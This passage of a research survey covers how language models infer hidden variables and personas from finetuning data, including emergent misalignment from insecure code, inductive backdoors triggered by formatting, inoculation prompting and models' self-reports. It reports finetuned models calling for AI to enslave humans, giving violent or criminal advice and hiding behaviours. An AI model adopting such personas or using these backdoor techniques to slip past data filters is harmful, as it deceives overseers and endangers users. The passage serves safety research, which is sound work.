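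Each score is the correct answer's average rank among ten candidates, where 0 is best and random guessing averages 4.5. With true rules, the scores were between 0.00 and 0.13. With the languages shuffled, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese, they ranged from 0.19 for Gemma 2 to 4.55 for Qwen 2. The models also learned arbitrary rules linking countries to programming languages, professions to colours and sports to music, scoring below 2 in 14 of 15 cases. A model that had learned only which kind of word to give would average 2, so a score just below 2 is weak evidence that it learned the rule. But many scores were well below 2, and four people per group could be enough to learn a rule.

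Huang and colleagues explain this with a preference for simple solutions, which they proved for a one-layer transformer. Training tends to find weights with a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is low when a few patterns account for the whole matrix. A two-by-two example shows the effect. The rows are two people, the columns are "lives in Paris" and "speaks French", and only the second person's language is missing:

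| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 1 | 1 |
| Second person | 1 | x |

For x up to 1, the nuclear norm is

√(4 + (1 − x)²)

and above 1 it is 1 + x. It is therefore smallest at x = 1, so the simplest way to complete the table is to infer that the second person speaks French. The calculation would be the same if the second column were "writes programs in Java". Nothing in it depends on whether the rule makes sense, only on how consistently the two columns go together.

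### Recognising a chatbot from its description

In the experiments described so far, the model had to generalise from examples. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model that first learns a general description can then recognise a case of it. (Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation.) They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, with no examples of the chatbots talking. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

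The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier answers were in German, and asked for its name. It gave the name Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% with no earlier conversation. It failed to identify the other two, and examples of Axolotl's style made it less likely to give that name. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, failed on all three.

In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o in stages on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. The model that had read the descriptions reached 50% after four stages, while one that hadn't needed seven. The first model may have inferred that it was Axolotl and acted accordingly. It gave that name more often in the early stages, but this began to decline after the second stage, while its use of words beginning with vowels rose sharply from the fourth. The descriptions clearly made the behaviour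 easier to learn, but the model may not have learned it by identifying itself as Axolotl.

Imran and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The model might reason in two hidden steps, from German text to "answers in German" and then to Pangolin. Or training might have placed the name and the description so close together in the model's representations that activating one also activates the other. Only the first mechanism would let a model answer a question such as which chatbot could *not* have written the text, but the researchers didn't test this.

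### Facts that models can't reverse

Models fail almost completely at some inferences that look much easier than identifying Paris. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who composed the work, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked who Uriah Hawthorne was. With facts that put the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and zero in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

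The loss explains much of this. For a sentence that mentions A and then B, it is

−ln p(A) − ln p(B | A)

The loss on a forward example has no term for p(A | B), the probability needed to answer the reverse question. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, the forward example doesn't directly reinforce the reverse prediction. A perfectly consistent reasoner could derive p(A | B) with Bayes' rule, but training doesn't force a network's answers to different prompts to be consistent.

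The same problem seems to affect facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the finetuning result because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. Models don't have this problem when the fact is in the prompt.

Yet Treutlein and colleagues' models could invert functions, finding x from f(x) after seeing only the opposite order. The researchers suggest that this worked because the model already knew how to invert simple functions. A model that knows f subtracts 1 can work backwards, but no general rule leads from a composer's work to an invented name.

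The reversal curse depends on the training data and method. Ma, Huang and colleagues (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, 2026) raised a small model's success on reversals from nearly zero to 50% by changing the mix of training data. But a model that answers reversals correctly may still lack a single representation of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, 2026) studied training methods that overcome the curse. They found that these methods work by making the model predict A, and that the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries.

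### Letting the model reason before it answers

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, found similar failures in a more recent model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They finetuned it on documents about invented categories, with the same structure as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". The finetuned model often failed to infer the equivalent of "dogs are warm-blooded", although it could draw such conclusions when the documents were in its prompt.

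The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to recall relevant facts and reason in writing before answering. After this training, it drew conclusions that combined two facts about as well as when it had the documents in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning had not covered. Adding written-out inferences to the training data helped only with the set of facts those inferences came from.

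Plain reversals remained hard. When asked which invented celebrity was a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model listed names it could recall, recalled what each person had done and rejected those that didn't fit. This avoids the reversal, because it uses the facts only in their original direction, from name to description. It can work only if the model lists the right name, and the model sometimes recalled the descriptions incorrectly. Its accuracy was well above zero, but far below its accuracy when the facts were in its prompt.

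Finetuning worked better than prompting in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, but worse here. The models and tasks were very different. Finding a city requires averaging thousands of noisy hints, which gradual training does well, while combining two exact facts requires recalling both at once. *Latent learning* (2025) makes the related argument that models have trouble using information stored in their weights for purposes that didn't matter when they learned it, and that retrieving the original text can help.

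These cases fall outside the strict definition of out-of-context reasoning because the model reasons in writing, but such reasoning still matters for practical forecasts. A model that fails to state a deleted fact immediately may still work it out if it can reason before answering, so a developer who tests only immediate answers could underestimate what the model can infer.

### Which variables to expect

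Before finetuning, a forecaster can check whether the model already has the concept by telling it the hidden value and asking the test questions. If it can't name a dish from a city when told which city it is, it probably won't name one after training on distances. The concept doesn't have to be common, as x + 883 shows, but the model must be able to express it. The forecaster should also look for a more familiar alternative that fits the evidence roughly as well. Ankara would probably have passed the first check, but the finetuned model still answered Istanbul.

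Models are more likely to infer simple variables that one change can capture across the whole dataset, such as a single identity for a code name. They are less likely to become able to state rules with several parts, exceptions or triggers. Inferred values are also harder to use in more complex tasks. GPT-3.5 could define many functions, but when it had to apply one function to another's output, it beat the baseline by only 6%, even after practice on other functions.

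Consistency of the evidence is the easiest condition to calculate. For a coin or a location, standard statistics give the number of observations an ideal learner would need, and a model may need many more. For rules like the one about Paris and French, the prediction from Huang and colleagues' theory depends on the share of people for whom the training data include both facts. Consistent evidence for a false rule has just as much effect, so the forecaster has to examine which patterns the dataset contains as well as which rules are true.

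These conditions predict results better for groups of variables than for single ones. They do not explain why GPT-3.5 could define x − 1 but not x + 5, and Treutlein and colleagues could only suggest possible causes, such as chance or the way the model splits text into tokens. They also picked tasks they expected to work and adjusted the difficulty until the tasks worked, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often a model would infer a hidden variable that nobody had selected for testing.

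## The kind of speaker implied by narrow training data

The answers in a finetuning dataset are also evidence about who is giving them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that stay the same across one speaker's documents. In finetuning, the speaker is usually an AI assistant. If a few hundred answers imply that the assistant has a different persona, the model's behaviour can change on subjects those answers don't cover.

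### Insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known case. The researchers finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. The model then gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned a model on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new tasks. They also asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. They counted 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and others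 gave violent advice. They use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

In control experiments, training on secure code didn't cause broad misalignment. Neither did training the model to stop refusing harmful requests. That model helped with bad requests but rarely volunteered anything malicious. The most informative control kept the insecure code and changed only the user's message, which now asked for a vulnerability, for example to use in a security class. The broad misalignment mostly disappeared. The code therefore can't be the whole cause, and the researchers concluded that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply.

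A referee for *Nature* disagreed, arguing in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the benign request might act as a strong cue that overrides the effect, without the model inferring anyone's intent. This control can't distinguish between the two explanations because it changes only the user's message.

The effect also appeared with a dataset of number sequences. The researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and finetuned GPT-4o on the results with the instruction removed. Many of the numbers had negative associations. The finetuned model gave misaligned answers most often when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in Python also made them give misaligned answers more often, even in models that had seemed unaffected. A forecast of this behaviour therefore has to specify the test questions as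 well as the model and dataset.

Even a pretrained model with no safety training, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave many misaligned answers after training on insecure code. This counts against an early idea that the safety training of commercial assistants made them fragile. But the model responded to everything with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, and some of its answers were hard to classify.

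### How large the effect is

Betley and colleagues found misalignment rates of almost zero in weaker models, 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. Owain Evans, who supervised the research, suggested a reason in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (2026). A model can recognise that the assistant is behaving badly only if it detects the vulnerability and infers that the user didn't ask for it and may not spot it, and weaker models may fail at some of this.

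The measured rate also depends on the choice of questions. The researchers had picked the eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was only 6%, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out. The *Nature* referee noted that the other models scored about 3% or less on those questions. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 scored much higher, and that the exact rate mattered less than the existence of the effect. That is a reasonable answer about safety, since even a few malicious answers in a hundred would be unacceptable in a product, but it is less satisfactory for forecasting, because a forecast of "some misalignment" would be equally correct whether the rate was 3% or 50%.

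*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time. Training on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports raised the rate to as much as 40%, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. These datasets are much closer to the test questions than code is, because they also consist of people asking for advice in ordinary English. The higher rates show that models trained on bad advice in one subject readily give it in others, but they are weaker evidence about how training on code affects the advice a model gives.

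Another group, Chua and colleagues, trained two models on harmful advice in three fields. The table shows the share of misaligned answers that *Nature*'s review file lists for those models. It also includes the group's result for Qwen3-32B trained on insecure code, as Schreiber and Goldstein report it.

| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Legal advice | 5% | 40% |
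| Security advice | 14% | 51% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 48% |

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. They measured misalignment as the difference between the secure and insecure versions on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant difference both times. Three others showed one once. Across all the models, size correlated with the strength of the effect at 0.67. So for insecure code, "no broad change" would have been the right forecast for most open models.

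Researchers also disagree about what the finetuned model has become. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that the training removed an assistant's usual filters and left something more like an ordinary, sometimes unpleasant person. When GPT-4o judged who had written various answers, it rated the insecure-code model's answers as far more likely to be human-written than its own. This reading explains the model's crude opinions well. It explains less well why the model gives deliberately dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions, and why the control model that stopped refusing harmful requests didn't become broadly malicious.

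### Bird names, German cities and Israeli dishes

The training data doesn't have to contain bad behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a species of bird and the assistant gives a name that was common in the nineteenth century but isn't today. The model then acted in many other ways as if it were the nineteenth century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. According to Evans, it also expressed some of the period's views about women.

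In a second experiment, the assistant in the training data used the German names of cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. After training, the model behaved as though it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. German speakers used the same names in 1900, so the data fit several periods, and pretraining probably helped determine which one the model adopted.

The third and most ordinary dataset trained the model to name only Israeli foods when someone asked for a dish. The model then began to give one-sided pro-Israel answers to political questions. The researchers compared the model's internal features before and after training and found that features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features for Israeli food had not. This fits the behaviour, because learning only about food would not explain the change in political answers.

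A model can also infer a particular person from small clues, much as it identified "City 50337" as Paris from distances. The researchers wrote 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler, none of which identified him on its own. A model finetuned on them took on his identity and political views. When the researchers gave these examples distinctive formatting and mixed them into a much larger set of normal ones, the persona appeared only in response to that formatting. A filter that checks examples one at a time would not flag any of these details.

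These effects are unreliable. The researchers reproduced some of them in open models, but Evans said in 2026 that the bird names changed some models and not others, and that his team was still trying to understand why. Another experiment tested whether a model could work out that numbers in a code stood for US presidents. Some training runs succeeded and others failed, though they differed only in their random seed.

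### Three explanations for the same answers

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird result as an approximate form of Bayesian selection. Finetuning favours explanations of the data that make it probable (a high *likelihood*) and that were already plausible to the model (a high *prior*). They compare three:

- The assistant is a modern AI.
- The assistant speaks from the nineteenth century on every subject.
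- The assistant speaks from the nineteenth century only when someone asks about birds.

As an invented example, suppose a modern assistant gives an archaic bird name 5% of the time, while each of the other two speakers gives one 95% of the time. Suppose also that the model initially assigns the modern assistant a much higher probability than the other two, and the bird-only speaker a much lower probability than the general one. The table shows these probabilities updated by Bayes' rule after each archaic name.

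| Explanation | Prior | Chance of an archaic name | After 1 example | After 3 examples | After 208 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern assistant | 99% | 5% | 83.9% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Nineteenth century on every subject | 0.99% | 95% | 15.9% | 97.6% | 99% |
| Nineteenth century for birds only | 0.01% | 95% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1% |

Three examples are enough to make the modern assistant improbable. But the general speaker remains 99 times as probable as the bird-only one, however many examples follow:

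P(general | data) / P(bird-only | data) = (0.95 / 0.95)²⁰⁸ · (0.0099 / 0.0001) = 99

The likelihoods cancel because both speakers answer questions about birds in the same way. If we swapped their priors, the bird-only speaker would be more probable by the same margin. This is another case of the identifiability problem, which no amount of data about birds can solve.

Data on other subjects could distinguish the two speakers. Suppose the training set included a modern answer to a question about recent inventions, and the general speaker would give such an answer 5% of the time and the bird-only speaker 95% of the time. One such answer would cut the odds in favour of the general speaker from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and a second would make the bird-only speaker nearly four times as probable as the general one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an early talk, Evans (2025) offered a similar explanation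 for the insecure-code result, saying that training encouraged malicious behaviour in code and nothing in the data encouraged the model to stay helpful elsewhere.

Real models need far more than two counterexamples. Betley and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which researchers mixed insecure code with good examples, and insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the mixture to cause broad misalignment. A smaller share can still cause bad behaviour in particular contexts. Evans described a dataset of recipes that were normal except for the seafood dishes, which were unsafe. The model trained on it gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. It had learned something narrower than "the assistant is malicious" but wider than "the assistant gives bad seafood recipes", so a forecaster who considered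 only those two explanations would not have predicted the result.

### Why the broad explanation has the higher prior

Forecasting with the Bayesian account requires knowing the model's prior, which nobody can observe directly in a commercial model. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that the prior comes from pretraining. GPT-4.1 was trained on a great deal of text by nineteenth-century writers, and presumably on none by people who write as if they lived in that century only when naming birds. The fine-tuning was also light, with three passes through 208 examples, so the model probably had to rely on representations it already had. Evans makes the same argument about insecure code, since an assistant who is kind and honest except when writing Python would be a very odd character.

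Turner, Soligo and colleagues found a way to test this with bad medical advice. They first needed a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally otherwise, and ordinary finetuning produced broad misalignment instead. As they describe in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + β · (divergence from the original model on other subjects)

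The divergence is zero when the finetuned model gives every possible answer the same probability as the original model did, and β sets its weight. This worked, so a model can learn the narrow behaviour, but it is still unclear why it doesn't do so by default.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) compared the two solutions and found that the broad one was more efficient and more stable. It was more efficient because it matched the narrow solution's performance on the training data with a smaller *parameter norm*, meaning a smaller overall change to the model's weights. Training tends to favour small changes, much as it favours simple patterns when models learn rules about fictional people, so this preference acts like a prior. The broad solution was more stable because it lost less performance when the researchers slightly disturbed the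 weights.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the research update proposed another advantage for the broad solution. A narrowly misaligned model has to decide whether each question is medical, and a wrong decision is costly. Suppose the broad solution gives every training answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. If the narrow solution does the same for 98% of questions but mistakes 2% for non-medical ones and gives their answers a probability of 0.001, its loss is

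−0.98 ln 0.9 − 0.02 ln 0.001 = 0.241

which is more than twice as high. In practice, then, the likelihoods of the two explanations may not be exactly equal, and rare mistakes could count heavily against the narrow one.

These measurements are the strongest support for the Bayesian account because they make "simpler" measurable. Their use for forecasting is limited, since the researchers had to train both versions before they could compare them. Betley, Cocola and colleagues proposed the same test for the bird names only as future work.

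The timing of emergent misalignment fits the account less well. If the broad persona were the easiest way to explain insecure code, it should appear as the model learns to write the code. But Schreiber and Goldstein examined copies of models saved during training and found that the models had learned, on average, 93% of the task before any significant misalignment appeared. The researchers attribute the misalignment to overtraining and recommend stopping early. A weak broad change might have appeared earlier without reaching significance. Still, the result suggests that these models first learned something fairly narrow, which a simple contest between fixed explanations would not predict.

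### The assistant as one character among many

Marks and colleagues developed the idea of a speaker more fully in *The persona selection model* (2026). As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Further finetuning can shift the model towards a different character or change the Assistant's traits. Evans describes the insecure-code model as a mixture in which the old helpful persona still gives most of the answers and various malicious ones give the rest.

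Some evidence comes from models' activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the activations of several models as they play different characters. The difference between the default Assistant and the average of the other characters aligns with the direction along which the characters vary most. The OpenAI researchers found that training had strengthened a "toxic persona" feature in models with emergent misalignment, and that this feature then became active on questions unrelated to code.

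*Story Imprinting* tests the idea through behaviour by finetuning models only on third-person stories about human characters, which contain no direct evidence about the Assistant. The characters' traits could still transfer to the Assistant. This suggests that models use some of the same representations for people in stories and for the Assistant, and that forecasters should look at the characters a dataset describes as well as those who speak in it.

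The *Nature* referee argued that the model "just infers a latent objective" from the insecure code and applies it elsewhere. Betley and colleagues strongly disagreed, because the misaligned answers didn't serve any consistent goal. A model with an objective should pursue it across situations. The observed behaviour looks more like that of a model with a nasty character, which might give dangerous advice to one user and praise dictators to the next.

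### A forecast about sports fans that failed

Most of these explanations came after the results, but Terry (2026) made a prediction before the experiment in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. He finetuned one copy of the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples each. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

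Both models' politics changed, but not in that way. Terry asked for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine questions fixed in advance, on subjects such as abortion and immigration. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine. The finetuned models spread their probability much more widely, and their answers resembled each other. Both supported gun rights, usually a conservative position, more than the original did, but they also supported abortion, usually a liberal one.

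Terry suggests that the models may have learned mainly to express opinions. The original model tends to deny having any, while every training example gives a definite answer to a question about a favourite. In Bayesian terms, both datasets are strong evidence that the speaker is opinionated and only weak evidence about the speaker's politics, which would explain why the two models changed in similar ways. But this is another after-the-fact explanation, and the models may simply have become less coherent. When Terry asked one of them why it had rated its support for gay marriage at 1, it sometimes replied that marriage equality is a basic human right.

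People associate Southern teams with conservative politics, just as they associate Israeli food with Israel, but only the second association predicted the direction of the change. Because a persona forecast based on a plausible stereotype can easily be wrong, a forecaster needs to estimate how strongly the data support each trait of the imagined speaker.

### Changing what the answers imply

If models infer a speaker from the answers in their training data, a developer can try to supply a more innocent explanation for those answers. *Inoculation prompting* does this by adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removing it when people use the model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that tells the model it writes insecure code but is otherwise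 helpful and harmless.

The invented numbers for the bird names show why this could work. If the user asks for the nineteenth-century name every time, a modern assistant will also give it 95% of the time. All three explanations then have the same likelihood, so the probability of the modern assistant stays at its prior of 99%. The control with a benign reason for the insecure code works the same way, because a helpful assistant would write flawed code for a security teacher.

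Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result in which inoculation cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3%. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude.

But the bad behaviour may only be hidden. Restoring the inoculation prompt, or using a similar one, can bring back the misalignment, as can other cues that resemble the training data. *Conditional misalignment* also finds that this behaviour is broad once triggered. Including written reasoning in the training examples cut the rate of misalignment under the exact trigger from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1.

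One result complicates the Bayesian explanation of why inoculation works. *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* describes training on misaligned conversations with strange system prompts. Like inoculation prompts, these limited the misalignment to situations like the training data or to conversations with the strange prompt. A strange prompt that doesn't ask for bad behaviour gives a helpful assistant no reason to behave badly, so it shouldn't make the innocent explanation more likely. The prompt may instead give the model an easy condition to attach the behaviour to, and ordinary inoculation may work partly for the same reason.

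Betley, Cocola and colleagues expect inoculation to help with their datasets too, but they point out that a developer has to know which generalisation to prevent. Someone teaching a model old bird names would have to suspect that the training could give it a nineteenth-century persona before they could write the inoculation prompt.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Evans said that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted emergent misalignment. Before publishing, his team ran what he called "a little survey", asking people to predict the result without revealing that the team had already found it. The respondents did not expect it. Soligo and colleagues describe the survey as pre-registered and the respondents as experts. Evans did not say how many people took part or give figures for their answers, so his account supports the claim that the result was surprising but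 doesn't show how far off the predictions were.

The survey also covered a result that had already surprised the researchers who ran it. Experts will look bad on any question chosen this way, even if they predict most finetuning results correctly. A fairer test would include many datasets, some with unremarkable effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to this, with 64 datasets. Machine-learning researchers picked the right side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

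One *Nature* referee found it "very surprising" that training on insecure code made a model hostile towards people. Another thought, after seeing the result, that it followed from earlier work showing that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Betley and colleagues answered that refusing a bad request is different from volunteering harm in reply to a harmless one. In their control experiment, a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests did not become broadly malicious, which supports their answer. A forecaster who relied on the earlier work would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

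Betley, Cocola and colleagues say they have no general theory of which narrow datasets will cause which broad changes, and they think one may be difficult to find. They discovered the bird-name effect by accident during other research. Their Bayesian account suggests that a forecaster could list the speakers who might have given the answers, estimate how well each one fits, and ask which of them the model already represents well. For the bird names, a nineteenth-century speaker would be near the top of most people's lists. This method is much less useful for predicting how often the new persona will appear. Even among models trained on insecure code, that rate has ranged from 0% to about 50%.

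Developers face the same problem with data that nobody designed to be strange. Ye and colleagues describe a dataset that Anthropic used to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7. After deployment, it turned out that the dataset had made the model less honest. Evans gave another example, in which Anthropic trained internal models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure dangerous abilities. The company wanted these models to be purely obedient, but they also developed some malicious tendencies, and the staff who used them to develop new models didn't know about these tendencies.

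## What models infer about their own training

Anthropic's staff might have noticed the malicious tendencies of those internal models sooner if they could ask the models about themselves. How well asking works depends on what a model infers about its own training. It could infer what behaviour the training has produced, when it learned a particular thing, or what kind of training process it is in.

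Models get different kinds of evidence about the behaviour they are trained to show, the timing of their training data, and how they are trained and tested. Training examples that all show the same tendency are evidence of the behaviour being trained. No document records when in training it will be used, so timing can only leave a trace in the model's parameters. Public text explains how companies train and test AI, but a model still has to infer that the text applies to itself.

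### Describing a behaviour that no example names

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues finetuned models to prefer gambles to guaranteed payments. The word "risk" never appeared in the training data, yet the models described themselves as risk-loving. The researchers found similar results with models finetuned to write insecure code, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites one that could state, "The code I write is insecure". In a third task, models learned to manipulate a user into saying a secret word, and could then give hints about the word.

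*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* repeated all three tasks on open models. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the trained behaviour.

| Trained behaviour | Model | Example of a question | Matching answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing gambles | Gemma 2 9B | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Is your code secure or insecure? | 82% |
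| Making the user say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Making the user say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | The same, with "spring" | 68% |

These scores are high, but most of the questions suggest the answer. The self-descriptions also have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge, because a single steering vector could produce nearly all of them. If finetuning makes everything connected with risk more likely, the model will choose the gamble and also answer "risk" without examining its own behaviour. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, and each worked poorly on the other task, which is evidence against a general ability to observe one's own behaviour.

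The persona account from the previous section would have predicted this result. Risky choices are evidence that the speaker loves risk, and people who love risk usually describe themselves that way.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models with emergent misalignment describe themselves as misaligned, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They finetuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse the effect with correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil. One way they got these self-ratings was to have the model answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood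 for a trait.

| Stage (average of three sizes) | Measured harmfulness, 0 to 1 | Self-rated harmfulness, 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 models, including the originals, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But in the second row of the table, the trivia models rated themselves much less harmful after the correction than the insecure-code models did before it, even though they were still slightly more harmful. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have greatly overestimated how well the correction worked. Vaugrante and colleagues also acknowledge that the training may teach models to call themselves misaligned without any introspection.

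### Self-knowledge or a good guess

A model that knows how AI assistants usually behave can also often describe itself accurately by assuming that it is typical. To show self-knowledge, it has to describe itself more accurately than someone with the same general information but no access to the model could.

*Looking Inward* (2024) reports a control of this kind, in which models trained to predict properties of their own responses did better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks, at least after training to report it.

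The most extensive test gave a much more negative result. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, then asked them to predict their own behaviour in different situations. For example, one evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each of many academic subjects when the user objected. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions didn't help identify the subjects where it gave way most often. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across 12 model versions from six companies.

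| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves and shown the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

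Asking models to predict their own behaviour gave no advantage over asking them about AI in general. It also added a bias, because models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for other AI agents. Leading models did not clearly do better than smaller ones. The negative result means little where all models behave alike, since a model then has hardly anything individual to know about itself. But in some of the evaluations, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model.

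These findings are compatible with the ones about gambling. Finetuning on gambles pushes a model strongly in one direction, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about small differences in behaviour between situations, which nobody had deliberately trained into the models. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its response to one prompt in a single pass and can be taught to report that response with further training, but that it never computes its average behaviour over many prompts.

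Models often fail to report even deliberately trained behaviours when the question is open. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked finetuned models questions such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters all described the trained behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time. They then trained a small add-on, similar to the LoRA adapters described earlier, on hundreds of finetuned models with known behaviours. On behaviours they had not been trained to report, models with the add-on gave correct descriptions 37.7% of the time at the smallest size and 77.3% at the largest. With the add-on, 50 of the 56 models in AuditBench, a collection of models trained to hide their behaviour, also gave at least one correct description.

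The models therefore contained the information long before they could state it. The add-on seems especially sensitive to changes in a model. It reported two hidden behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they came from later finetuning, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already present in the model used to train the add-on. Some of its reports are false, so a developer would still need to check them.

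### When the model learned something

Training data contains plenty of evidence about a model's behaviour, but normally none about the order in which the model will read the documents. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that models represent this order anyway. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a random string so that pretraining gave no clues, and divided the people into six groups. They then finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on the facts about each group in turn.

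They then asked the model a question about each person that it had not seen in training, and recorded its activations. The average activations for the six groups lay roughly along a line in the order of training. A linear probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, when tested on people it had not been trained on. The researchers also finetuned a model that had learned two groups to say which group a person came from. It was right 79.8% of the time for people left out of that finetuning. There is no evidence that models use or state this information without that extra training.

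Several controls support the result. Probe accuracy fell to 50%, or chance, when the researchers mixed the groups from the start, used a model without finetuning or shuffled the probe's labels. Another possible explanation was that recent facts just produce larger activations or more confident answers. To test this, the researchers selected examples from two groups so that six properties of the activations had the same distribution in both, and did the same with seven properties of the model's output. At most positions in the text, the probes did about as well with these examples as with a random selection of the same size.

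The probes seem to detect how recently the model saw something, rather than when it first saw it. Retraining the model on an old group moved that group to the recent end of the line, and training on a group for longer moved it further in that direction. People the model had never seen were at the opposite end.

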